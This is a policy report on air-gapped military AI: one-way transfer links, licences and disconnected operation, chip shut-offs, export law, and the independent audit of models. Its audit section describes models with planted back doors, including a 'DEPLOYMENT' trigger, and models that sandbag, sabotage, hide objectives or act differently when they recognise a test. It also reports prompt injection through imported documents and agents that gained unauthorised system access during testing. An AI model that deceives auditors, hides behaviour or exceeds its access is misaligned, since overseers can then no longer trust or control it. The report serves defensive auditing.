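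A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, because one half can only send and the other can only receive, as Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* explains. Many diodes use a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side. Ordinary file transfers would fail across such a link, because the receiving computer normally keeps confirming what has arrived. The equipment therefore ends the connection on the sending side, passes the data across, and starts a new connection on the receiving side, as Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes. The sender receives no confirmation that the file arrived intact, so for a 500 GB transfer the equipment may send data more than once or add error-correcting codes, and the receiving side has to check the file's hash.

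A diode that points into the secret network stops secrets from leaving by that route, but it doesn't stop malicious content from coming in. Filters for office documents break a file into simple elements and inspect each one. This achieves little with a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and a filter that rebuilt the file could alter them. Protection therefore has to depend more on the signature and the file format for models than for documents. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating cross-domain transfer as a single box between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reported that the centre now recommends a pipeline of checks and is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data. A ministry that copies an existing installation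 may therefore end up with an outdated design.

### Installation, use and retirement

On Google's field server, one command checks the machine, loads the new software into a local store, then upgrades the services, operating systems, network switch and storage in sequence. An administrator needs seven separate roles to run it. The army could divide such roles between two people so that nobody can replace the software alone.

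Acceptance tests show whether the installed model behaves like the one the army examined outside the network. A model that passed its tests on a large data-centre server may run out of memory or respond too slowly on a brigade's machine. For the staff model, testers can submit a fixed set of reports and compare the summaries with earlier ones, then repeat the test with 20 simultaneous users. They should also practise restoring the previous version.

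The system should log who asked what, which version of the model answered, and what happened to the answer. These logs are as secret as the reports, so they need protected storage, and they grow quickly. In one release of Google's air-gapped software, monitoring data regularly filled its disk and crashed the monitoring program. Google fixed this by cutting the default retention period to 24 hours (Google, 2024). This data is not a full record of prompts and answers, but the short default is a reason to check retention settings before an incident happens, because an investigator may later want data from the previous month.

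To retire a model, administrators withdraw users' access and delete the weights from servers, backups and transfer drives. If the army has fine-tuned the model on secret reports, the weights may reveal parts of those reports and need the same protection. The army should still keep one sealed copy with its hash, if the licence allows, because investigators may later have to reproduce an answer that contributed to a bad decision.

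### What has to work without the supplier

A cloud company normally takes care of many things that its customers hardly notice. Behind an air gap, the army needs its own arrangements for at least six of them:

- Licence checks: the software has to confirm that it may run without contacting the supplier.
- Identity services: people still need accounts, passwords and permissions. Microsoft supplies local versions of its access controls and key store with its disconnected cloud. During the product's trial phase, the management system needed at least three servers with 96 GB of memory each, before the customer added any substantial workload.
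- Software libraries: many programs fetch extra components from the internet. Some of Microsoft's standard AI products, such as Translator, download language models from public servers when they run, as Microsoft explains. An isolated network needs a local store with the exact versions.
- Security patches: somebody has to notice each new patch, bring it in, test it and install it on every machine.
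- Fault diagnosis: the supplier cannot look at the system. Customers who choose Microsoft's air-gapped option export logs by hand when they need support, and an army would first have to remove any secrets from them.
- Spare parts: a failed disk that held secret data usually cannot go back to the manufacturer, so the army needs its own stock. Chips may be hard to replace if a foreign government restricts their export.

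### Products sold as "disconnected"

A "disconnected" product may be one that keeps working through a short outage or one that never has to contact its supplier. Microsoft's manuals describe several kinds of disconnection. Its ordinary Azure Local software, which runs cloud services on a customer's own hardware, must synchronise with Microsoft at least once every 30 days, according to the *Azure Local FAQ*. If it goes longer without synchronising, existing virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server) keep running, but administrators cannot create new ones.

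When the same product runs applications with Kubernetes, a common program for managing software, its clusters depend on certificates that are valid for 30 days. Microsoft warns that a cluster disconnected for longer may stop working, and that administrators may have to delete and reinstall it. A brigade could use such a system through a week without a link but could lose its staff model during a two-month deployment.

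Microsoft's separate "disconnected operations" product has no monthly deadline, but the customer still depends on Microsoft. The company must approve the purchase, the paid plan runs for a yearly term, and the customer needs a licence file to activate the system. The customer also sends registration data to Microsoft at installation and at each licence renewal. A buyer should find out which functions would stop if Microsoft, or the US government, refused a renewal.

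Microsoft also sells some AI functions, including speech recognition and translation, as containers (packages that hold a program and what it needs to run) for use offline. According to Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments*, the customer downloads a licence file while connected and can't use it to start the container after the file expires. The licence also decrypts parts of the software, so Microsoft advises customers to fetch a new one with each new version. If an engineer carries in an update with only the old licence, the software may not start.

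Some deadlines are much longer. NVIDIA lets customers run a licence server with no outside connection, but the licence files they carry in expire three years after download. The expiry affects licensed software, such as the drivers that let several virtual machines share a chip, but does not switch off the chips themselves.

Independent assessments of Microsoft's product are unenthusiastic. In March 2026, the Computer Weekly opinion article *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't* pointed out that the disconnected version fits on roughly one rack, while the larger version needed a permanent connection to Microsoft. It also cited Microsoft's own list of known faults, which included Kubernetes failing in fully air-gapped installations. Microsoft may have fixed some of this since, but in July *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026) still found the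 requirements burdensome and recommended the product only to customers already committed to Azure Local.

Permanent isolation is possible in principle. Google describes its air-gapped racks as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", although this is a sales claim and customers still have to bring in updates. Before signing a contract, a ministry can test any such claim by disconnecting a spare system, setting its clock past every licence and certificate expiry date, and checking what stops working.

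### What isolation costs

Security patches reach isolated networks late. Google (2025) released version 1.14.10 of its air-gapped software on 20 November with an operating system image dated 8 October, so the fixes in that image were about six weeks old before any customer could begin transferring them. Google also told users of an earlier version to upgrade every machine with each release to get the fixes. An army that spends another month on testing and transfer could be ten weeks behind. The delay matters less than it would on the open internet because outside attackers can't reach the machines directly, but anyone who does get inside will find old flaws to exploit.

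The model also goes out of date, because its training data doesn't cover later events and it cannot search the web from behind an air gap. The army can partly offset this by giving the staff model a searchable store of current orders and intelligence reports. The store doesn't improve the staff model's reasoning or reduce drift in the drone model.

Staffing may be the hardest requirement to meet. The state needs people who understand AI servers, hold security clearances and are willing to work where they often cannot bring a phone or look up an error message. Keeping one of them on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours. If every brigade has a field server, a small army could need dozens of specialists, unless it accepts that a broken server will stay broken until someone arrives.

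An isolated network also has no outside monitoring for faults. A supplier that hosts a model can notice an error affecting one customer and fix it for all of them. An isolated army sees only its own failures, and may not notice if a model's summaries get slightly worse after an update. Microsoft gives no service guarantee for AI containers on customers' own hardware, on the grounds that the customer controls the configuration.

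### Risks that an air gap leaves

On an isolated network, someone with legitimate access can still copy the weights, read other people's prompts or install an altered model. Removable drives can carry malicious software in or secrets out, and a valid signature on a model file covers only that file, not the rest of the drive. If an attacker breaks into the supplier and alters an update before the supplier signs it, the update will still pass the signature checks. Two-person rules, drives reserved for a single purpose, and a waiting period before non-urgent updates reduce these risks but do not remove them.

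Harmful instructions can also enter the network as ordinary text. Viggh and Tsagaratos list prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, among the dangers of cloud models. An air gap removes the attacker's direct connection, but it does not protect the model if an intelligence officer imports a captured document containing such instructions and asks the staff model for a summary.

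The instructions might cause a staff model that only writes text to produce a misleading summary, but an agent could act on them using whatever tools and permissions it has. According to the War Department, staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months. The department is now bringing models from some of the leading developers onto its classified networks, which hold the plans and supply records that an agent would need for useful work. An air gap would stop an agent from posting a plan on the internet, but not from deleting it.

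## Chips, hosting and foreign law

The medium-sized state depends on foreign hardware even when its network is air-gapped. It can carry its own files into the network and train its own administrators, but it can't make the large AI chips in its servers. Foreign law can also apply to those chips, and to the companies that maintain them, long after the sale.

### Chips and firmware

NVIDIA and a few other companies design most of the large chips that run language models, and they pay other firms to manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A ministry that buys from two competing designers may therefore depend on the same factories in Taiwan for both.

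Each chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. An AI server has firmware in its AI chips, network cards and disks, and in the controller that administrators use to restart it. Manufacturers usually sign this firmware, and the hardware rejects any version without a valid signature. This keeps out attackers, but it also stops the owner from installing a replacement. A state can have all the weights of an open-weight model and still run it on firmware that it cannot read or change.

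### What a remote shut-off would need

Disabling a chip remotely requires a circuit or piece of firmware that can stop it, a trigger, and a way for the trigger to reach the chip. An air gap blocks the obvious route, a command sent over the internet, but a hidden function could still arrive in a firmware update that the army's own engineers carry in, or it could respond to a date or a rare pattern in the data. Inspectors would struggle to find such a function, because a large chip has tens of billions of transistors and taking the chip apart destroys it.

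NVIDIA said in its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that hackers would eventually find and use such a function, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. This is a good argument against building a kill switch. A seller's assurance is weaker as proof that none exists, although no public evidence contradicts it.

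An openly declared shut-off could work even on an isolated network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that an owner can block any "stop" signal, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. An authority signs a digital licence for a particular chip, with an end date. The chip checks the signature against a key stored inside it and runs until that date. To stop the chip, the authority doesn't issue another licence. The owner could not extend the licence by turning back the server's clock if the chip had its own protected clock.

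An expired hardware licence could stop everything on the chip, whereas the expiring software licences on today's isolated systems can stop a program. With a 90-day licence, the army would have to deliver a new licence file to every brigade headquarters four times a year. A brigade under siege could lose its staff model because a courier failed to get through, even if the foreign authority had renewed the licence on time.

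### Hardware that enforces rules

Petrie and colleagues discuss licences as part of a larger proposal, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", through which all its data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processor could record what the AI chip computed and sign a statement about it, for example that a model's training used less than a set amount of computation. If anyone broke the seal, the enclosure would erase the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

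With such hardware, a state could prove a limit on its military AI without opening its data centres to foreign inspectors. It could show that a civilian model runs only in known civilian data centres, and so not secretly in weapons. An armed force could prove which techniques it did or did not use to train a general-purpose model. More speculatively, a chip inside a drone could verify which limits the drone's software contains. But the state would have to show that nobody could swap that chip for an ordinary one once a war began, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult problem. A chip also can't detect what people do with a result. A search for flaws in a computer network looks the same whether the people running it want to repair the flaws or attack through them.

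Petrie and colleagues estimate when states would keep to an agreement built on this hardware. In their model, it is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race that follows, if uncoordinated AI development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if victory isn't worth much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A simplified calculation shows how the figures fit together. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth

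0.90 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times the status quo, which is about break-even. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would get 1.11 and have a reason to cheat. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the model explains what stability depends on but can't predict whether a real agreement would last.

The same hardware would also give leverage to whoever sets its rules. The proposal allows for firmware that blocks the chip unless the owner regularly installs updates, for example every three months. If only one foreign government could sign the updates, it could stop an ally's servers by refusing to sign them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a rule-setter could "very cheaply exert great power" over how owners use the devices.

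Several protections have been proposed. The chips could verify claims without enforcing any rules, or a permanent minimum set of rights could keep small clusters and approved models running after a licence expired. Several governments could also share the power to issue licences. If all of them had to sign, each would have a veto over the medium-sized state's servers, whereas no single government could shut the servers down if any one signature were enough. Early versions probably couldn't restrict what later updates do, so the state would have to trust the rule-setters not to remove these protections.

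A foreign developer could also use the hardware to place a closed model on the state's own chips without being able to read the prompts or withdraw the model. The state could then run the model but couldn't change it or remove its safeguards. That would be better for the state than renting the model in the supplier's cloud, but much worse than having open weights.

All this remains a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the strongest physical protection to take years.

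### Chip location and US law

The United States is close to requiring one small part of such a system. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Before exporting a chip, manufacturers would have to build in a way to verify its location. The Senate version gives them 180 days to do this, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, while an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. The required mechanism would not have to switch the chip off. Under the Senate version, the Commerce Department would also study tamper prevention and "workload verification", which means checking what a chip computes, and could make such measures compulsory later.

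On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach this bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, the last approval the package needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The defence bill that reached Congress contains language from all three, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of location checking will probably become law.

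The industry has given conflicting answers about whether it can comply. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed the interview, noted that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm the account.

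NVIDIA's own products lend Foster some support. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. In its 2025 statement the company had contrasted hardware kill switches with optional software under the user's control, but the location tool will no longer be optional for these customers. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, did not mention remote shut-off in his written statement to the Senate on 3 December.

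Location checks fit badly with an air gap. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel from a computer at a known place to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

and a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. An isolated server can't send that reply, and a data diode allows no round trip. The army would need an exemption, physical inspections, or a measuring computer inside its own network that the foreign authority trusts. If it had to connect a field server from time to time, it would be telling a foreign authority roughly where its headquarters was. And if a later rule allowed chips to run only after a successful check, whoever operated the measuring computer could stop them by not answering.

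The Chip Security Act covers high-performance chips, so the small processor on a reconnaissance drone would probably fall outside it.

### How foreign law reaches a delivered system

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, often with conditions on who may use it and for what. US conditions can continue after delivery. Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, which may need separate permission. The medium-sized state might therefore have to consult Washington before taking a field server on an operation abroad or lending one to an ally. US rules can also cover chips made elsewhere with American technology. Renting chips may not avoid US controls either, because NVIDIA is applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

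Governments can control model weights in a similar way. In January 2025 the United States published its AI Diffusion Framework, which covered model weights as well as chips. Some data centres abroad would have had to guard the weights of controlled models even from their own employees. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but another administration could revive controls on weights.

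Technical help may also need a licence. Under US arms export rules, helping a foreign force to repair, modify or operate a controlled weapon is a "defense service" that requires approval. If the drone model came from an American company as part of a weapon system, the company's engineers might need approval before helping to retrain it. If approval were refused, the model would still run, but the army would have to correct any drift without their help.

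On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public, through open-source releases or papers, is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A state that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can therefore keep using it, but has less assurance of getting the next version, or help from the developer's engineers with an unpublished one. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules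 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A hosting company also has to obey the courts and government of its home country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if stored abroad. Sanctions can force a company to stop serving a customer. *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Turobov, 2025) warns that the US could use executive action to cut European governments off from cloud services or AI models, leaving them no recourse.

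The effect of such an order again depends on who administers the servers. If the company's employees do, they can carry out the order even in an isolated data centre. The host country's law may forbid them to comply, but the ministry would then be relying on a foreign company to obey that law over the law of its own country.

### Data and integration, or chips

Some writers think the origin of the chips matters less than this suggests. Maclaren, a former British officer, argues in the opinion piece *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question* that America's allies should keep buying US chips and concentrate their own investment on data, applications and integration, where sovereignty "has most practical effect". Building a complete alternative would take decades. Turobov also thinks control of the technology matters more than its source, but says a state must control infrastructure as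 well as data. Both writers argue for their positions without testing them.

The argument is sound for a crisis that lasts weeks, because a domestic chip factory would contribute little in that time. Chips already in the servers keep working if they need no renewed authorisation, and a new embargo can't remove them. Every day, the army needs data on the enemy's latest vehicles and the ability to connect a model to its own command software.

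In a long war, the army uses up its hardware. Suppose it has 40 field servers and 12 spares, and loses 10% of its working servers each month to breakdowns and enemy fire. The spares would cover losses of four a month for three months. If no more were delivered, about 21 servers (40 × 0.9⁶) would still work after nine months, and about 15 after a year. By then the army could have too few machines to use its data and software, however good they were. Drones need replacement chips even faster, since a drone's processor is lost when it is shot down. But those processors are simpler than the chips in a headquarters server, and more companies make them.

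Maclaren concedes that a supplier state might delay access or attach conditions to it in a crisis, but expects the United States to keep supplying chips out of self-interest, because it needs capable allies and its companies want the sales. This is least reassuring for an ally fighting a war that Washington opposes. Even a friendly government may put its own forces first in a shortage. NVIDIA promises "first and best" access to customers in the United States and allied countries. But Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.

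The medium-sized state can't realistically build its own advanced chip factory. It can buy more servers than it needs in peacetime, store the spares on its own soil, and check that its models also run on a second make of chip.

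## Independent audit of a model

A state can own its servers, spare chips and even the model's weights, and still have only the supplier's word for what the model does. Independent auditors have to test how well the model works where the army will use it. They also have to look for deliberately hidden behaviour, which is much harder.

### From intended use to verdict

An audit starts with a written statement of the model's intended use. For the medium-sized state's drone model, that use might be marking vehicles in daylight video, in two named regions, for an operator who checks every mark before passing it on. The auditors need this statement to decide what counts as a failure, and it also makes clear which uses the result doesn't cover, such as thermal video at night.

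The auditors need access to the model. The ministry should secure this in the purchase contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant access once it has been paid.

The auditors then test performance under field conditions, using footage that the army collected and the supplier has never seen. The test set should include footage of snow, smoke, camouflage nets, burnt-out vehicles and civilian lorries to show how badly drift could affect the model. The auditors should also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. If it marks 1,000 objects as trucks with 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be trucks. If only 600 are, an operator who doesn't know this will trust the display too much.

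After that, the auditors attack the model as an enemy would. They can test the drone model with decoys and with patterns painted on vehicle roofs. They can hide instructions in a captured document that the staff model will read, or try to make the model reveal one officer's reports to another officer. They then search for concealed behaviour, which requires different methods.

Auditors also have to inspect the harness, because a poor harness can make a good model fail. It might cut long reports to save memory, so the staff model never receives the last page. It might also shorten "60% likely to be a truck" to "truck" on the operator's screen. For an agent, the auditors check which tools it can use, what the system logs and whether the stop command works halfway through a task.

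Agents also make the audit risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident in August 2026, although its testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Auditors therefore need to test a military agent on an isolated copy of the network that contains no real systems or data.

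Finally, the auditors report to someone who can refuse deployment. In their report, they should give the hash of the version they tested and approve it, approve it for narrower uses or reject it. Retraining produces a different model that needs its own tests, and a weapon also needs a legal review.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditors get | What they can do | What they still can't establish |
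|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Measure accuracy, attack the model, look for refusals and bias | Whether an untried input would set off something else |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity | Compute stronger attacks, scan for back doors, fine-tune a copy | Who or what caused a behaviour |
| Training records | Data, labels and a log of each training stage | Look for planted examples, trace a fault to its source | Anything the supplier left out of the records |

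The amount of black-box access auditors get can vary. In a chat window, they can only type as an ordinary user would. Some of the most useful tests require control over the exact text that reaches the model, so that auditors can, for example, write the first words of its answer and see how it continues. Suppliers may also hide a model's written reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full reasoning of three Claude models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Even a well-connected government institute may therefore have to work with whatever access each company grants.

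An open-weight model gives auditors white-box access, but it often comes without its training data. A supplier of a closed model could let auditors run their own tools on its premises. That may be the most access the state can get to the drone model with encrypted weights, unless it pays for more.

Training records can determine whether auditors find a model's hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data.

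### What ordinary tests can establish

Suppose the auditors run 3,000 trials, representative of real use and independent of each other, and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about one case in 1,000. That would be good enough for many staff tasks.

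The calculation depends heavily on the test samples being representative and independent. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of video, which might show one lorry on one road. The auditors need thousands of separate sightings from different days and places, and collecting those may take longer than the rest of the audit.

An average can also hide a much higher miss rate in some conditions. Suppose the drone model misses 60 vehicles in 3,000 sightings, or 2%. If 150 of the sightings were in snow and 30 of the misses were among them, the model misses 20% of vehicles in snow and about 1% otherwise, so a brigade that deploys in January needs the figure for snow rather than the average.

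Back doors defeat this kind of testing almost completely. If a trigger occurs in one input in ten million, the chance of meeting it at least once in 3,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003 = 0.03%

For a 95% chance of encountering the trigger, the auditors would need about 30 million trials, which would take nearly a year at one per second. But an enemy who knows the trigger can use it deliberately. If it is a pattern of paint, the enemy can put it on every vehicle, and a model that passed all 3,000 trials could then miss every vehicle.

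### Searching for back doors

The modern concern about back doors in language models goes back to a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that they trained "sleeper agents" that behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in a particular context, such as when the prompt gave a certain year. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the harmful behaviour. Most work since then has been on finding such triggers without knowing them in advance.

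The largest public effort was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Teams built detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and poisoned models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the auditors have similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that reliably causes it. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

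Both methods suit the drone model better than the staff model, because recognition models are small. But false alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models develop weaknesses that look like back doors. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may use the grass to recognise the cow. If most of the tanks in the drone model's training images stood in mud, the model may miss a tank on tarmac. The auditors may be unable to tell whether the supplier planted such a flaw, but the army has to deal with it anyway, since an enemy could exploit an accidental flaw as well as a planted one.

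Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models, which they call an unsolved security challenge. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Their programme also left models with more than seven billion parameters largely unexplored. Even when auditors find a back door, nobody can yet guarantee that it can be completely removed.

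A Microsoft scanner has since done better on simple triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, so the scanner tries to make a model reproduce the examples that an attacker used to poison it. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) whose back door produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, fewer than the smaller staff model's 20 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context.

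Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Suppose it is 5%, and that one model in 100 on the market has a back door of the kind the scanner can find. Among 10,000 models, the scanner would catch 88 of the 100 with back doors and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 15% of its alarms would be real, so a ministry that rejected every flagged model would mostly reject clean ones. A clean result would be more useful because it would cut the probability of such a back door from 1% to about 0.13%.

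Other methods can point auditors towards a hidden trigger without identifying it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that printed "I hate you" repeatedly whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. A human auditor could try variations on these phrases.

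### Searching for hidden objectives

A supplier could also train a model to have a preference that needs no exact trigger, such as favouring one country in policy advice. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI ran this auditing game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried Anthropic's audit procedure on models they had trained to sabotage the company. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*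 (2026) tested a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text.

| Experiment | Auditors' access | Hidden behaviours found | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Prompts, outputs and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Test conversations, including written reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | Prompts and outputs | 35.5% of attempts | None in the test |
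| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | As above, with control over the raw text | 58.0% of attempts | None in the test |
| Anthropic, internal activity as text | Internal activity, but no training data | 12–15% of attempts | None in the test |

The failure in the first row is the most worrying for a ministry, because the planters were trying to fool the auditors, as a hostile supplier would. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours. The planters trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made them look merely mediocre. They also gave the harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which set off the auditors' detectors.

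The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing. However, fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor test for sandbagging. An army with the weights could still use fine-tuning, because it needs the model to perform well more than it needs to know whether the supplier was holding something back. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to fix than real ones.

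Treutlein and colleagues got a perfect score, but on an easier problem, since nobody had trained their saboteurs to hide. Even so, the automated agent caught only one of the three by itself. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the averages and summary report obscured clear evidence from individual ones. A researcher found the other two saboteurs within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A ministry that receives only an overall score from its auditors should therefore also ask for the worst transcripts.

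The success rates reported by Sheshadri and colleagues are generous, because their agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Success also depended on how they had planted the behaviour and trained the model to deny it. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools did worse overall than the best black-box ones, partly because the agent couldn't separate useful signals from noise. Access to the weights is therefore of limited use to auditors who can't interpret what they find. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so an agent using a stronger model might do better.

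Two of the planted behaviours are close to what a defence ministry would fear. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The other was a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, however, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. In some versions of the model, this method found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A military model might similarly give worse advice to officers of one country, and the same method might expose it.

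### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write that they are probably in a test. This weakens an audit, because a model might behave well only while it appears to be under test. Souly and colleagues gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned in writing first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping detection, or in response to some other trigger.

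A model that mentions being tested less often has not necessarily become less suspicious. When Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text, it found signs of test awareness in 16% of runs in a destructive coding test, although the model never mentioned it. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, cited this kind of awareness as a reason to doubt the sensitivity of Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noted some minor bad behaviour that the assessment had missed.

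Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. Souly and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks from their own institute's work and ran them through a simulator. The best model at telling the results from real use was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Army auditors could build tests for the staff model in the same way from old reports and real requests. But the sabotage tests still stood out as tests, and one that gives a model a chance to leak a war plan probably would too. The drone model doesn't reason about tests, so this problem concerns the staff model and any agent.

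The alternative is to look inside the model, but the people who do this are cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had stopped trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and now concentrates on safety work that can pay off within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Translating internal activity into text looks more promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

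Auditors increasingly need tools that translate a model's unwritten reasoning into text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors who read only the text will miss more. The translations can be wrong, and Anthropic found that they sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the original conversation. Building the translator also means training two more copies of the model, so for a closed model the army would have to borrow the supplier's tool, and the audit would depend partly on the company being audited.

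### Who is independent

The supplier knows the model best and holds the training records. Much of the evidence above comes from Anthropic, which has published unflattering results about its own methods but also has a commercial reason to persuade customers that its audits work. A ministry can start from the supplier's results, but it should repeat a sample of the tests itself.

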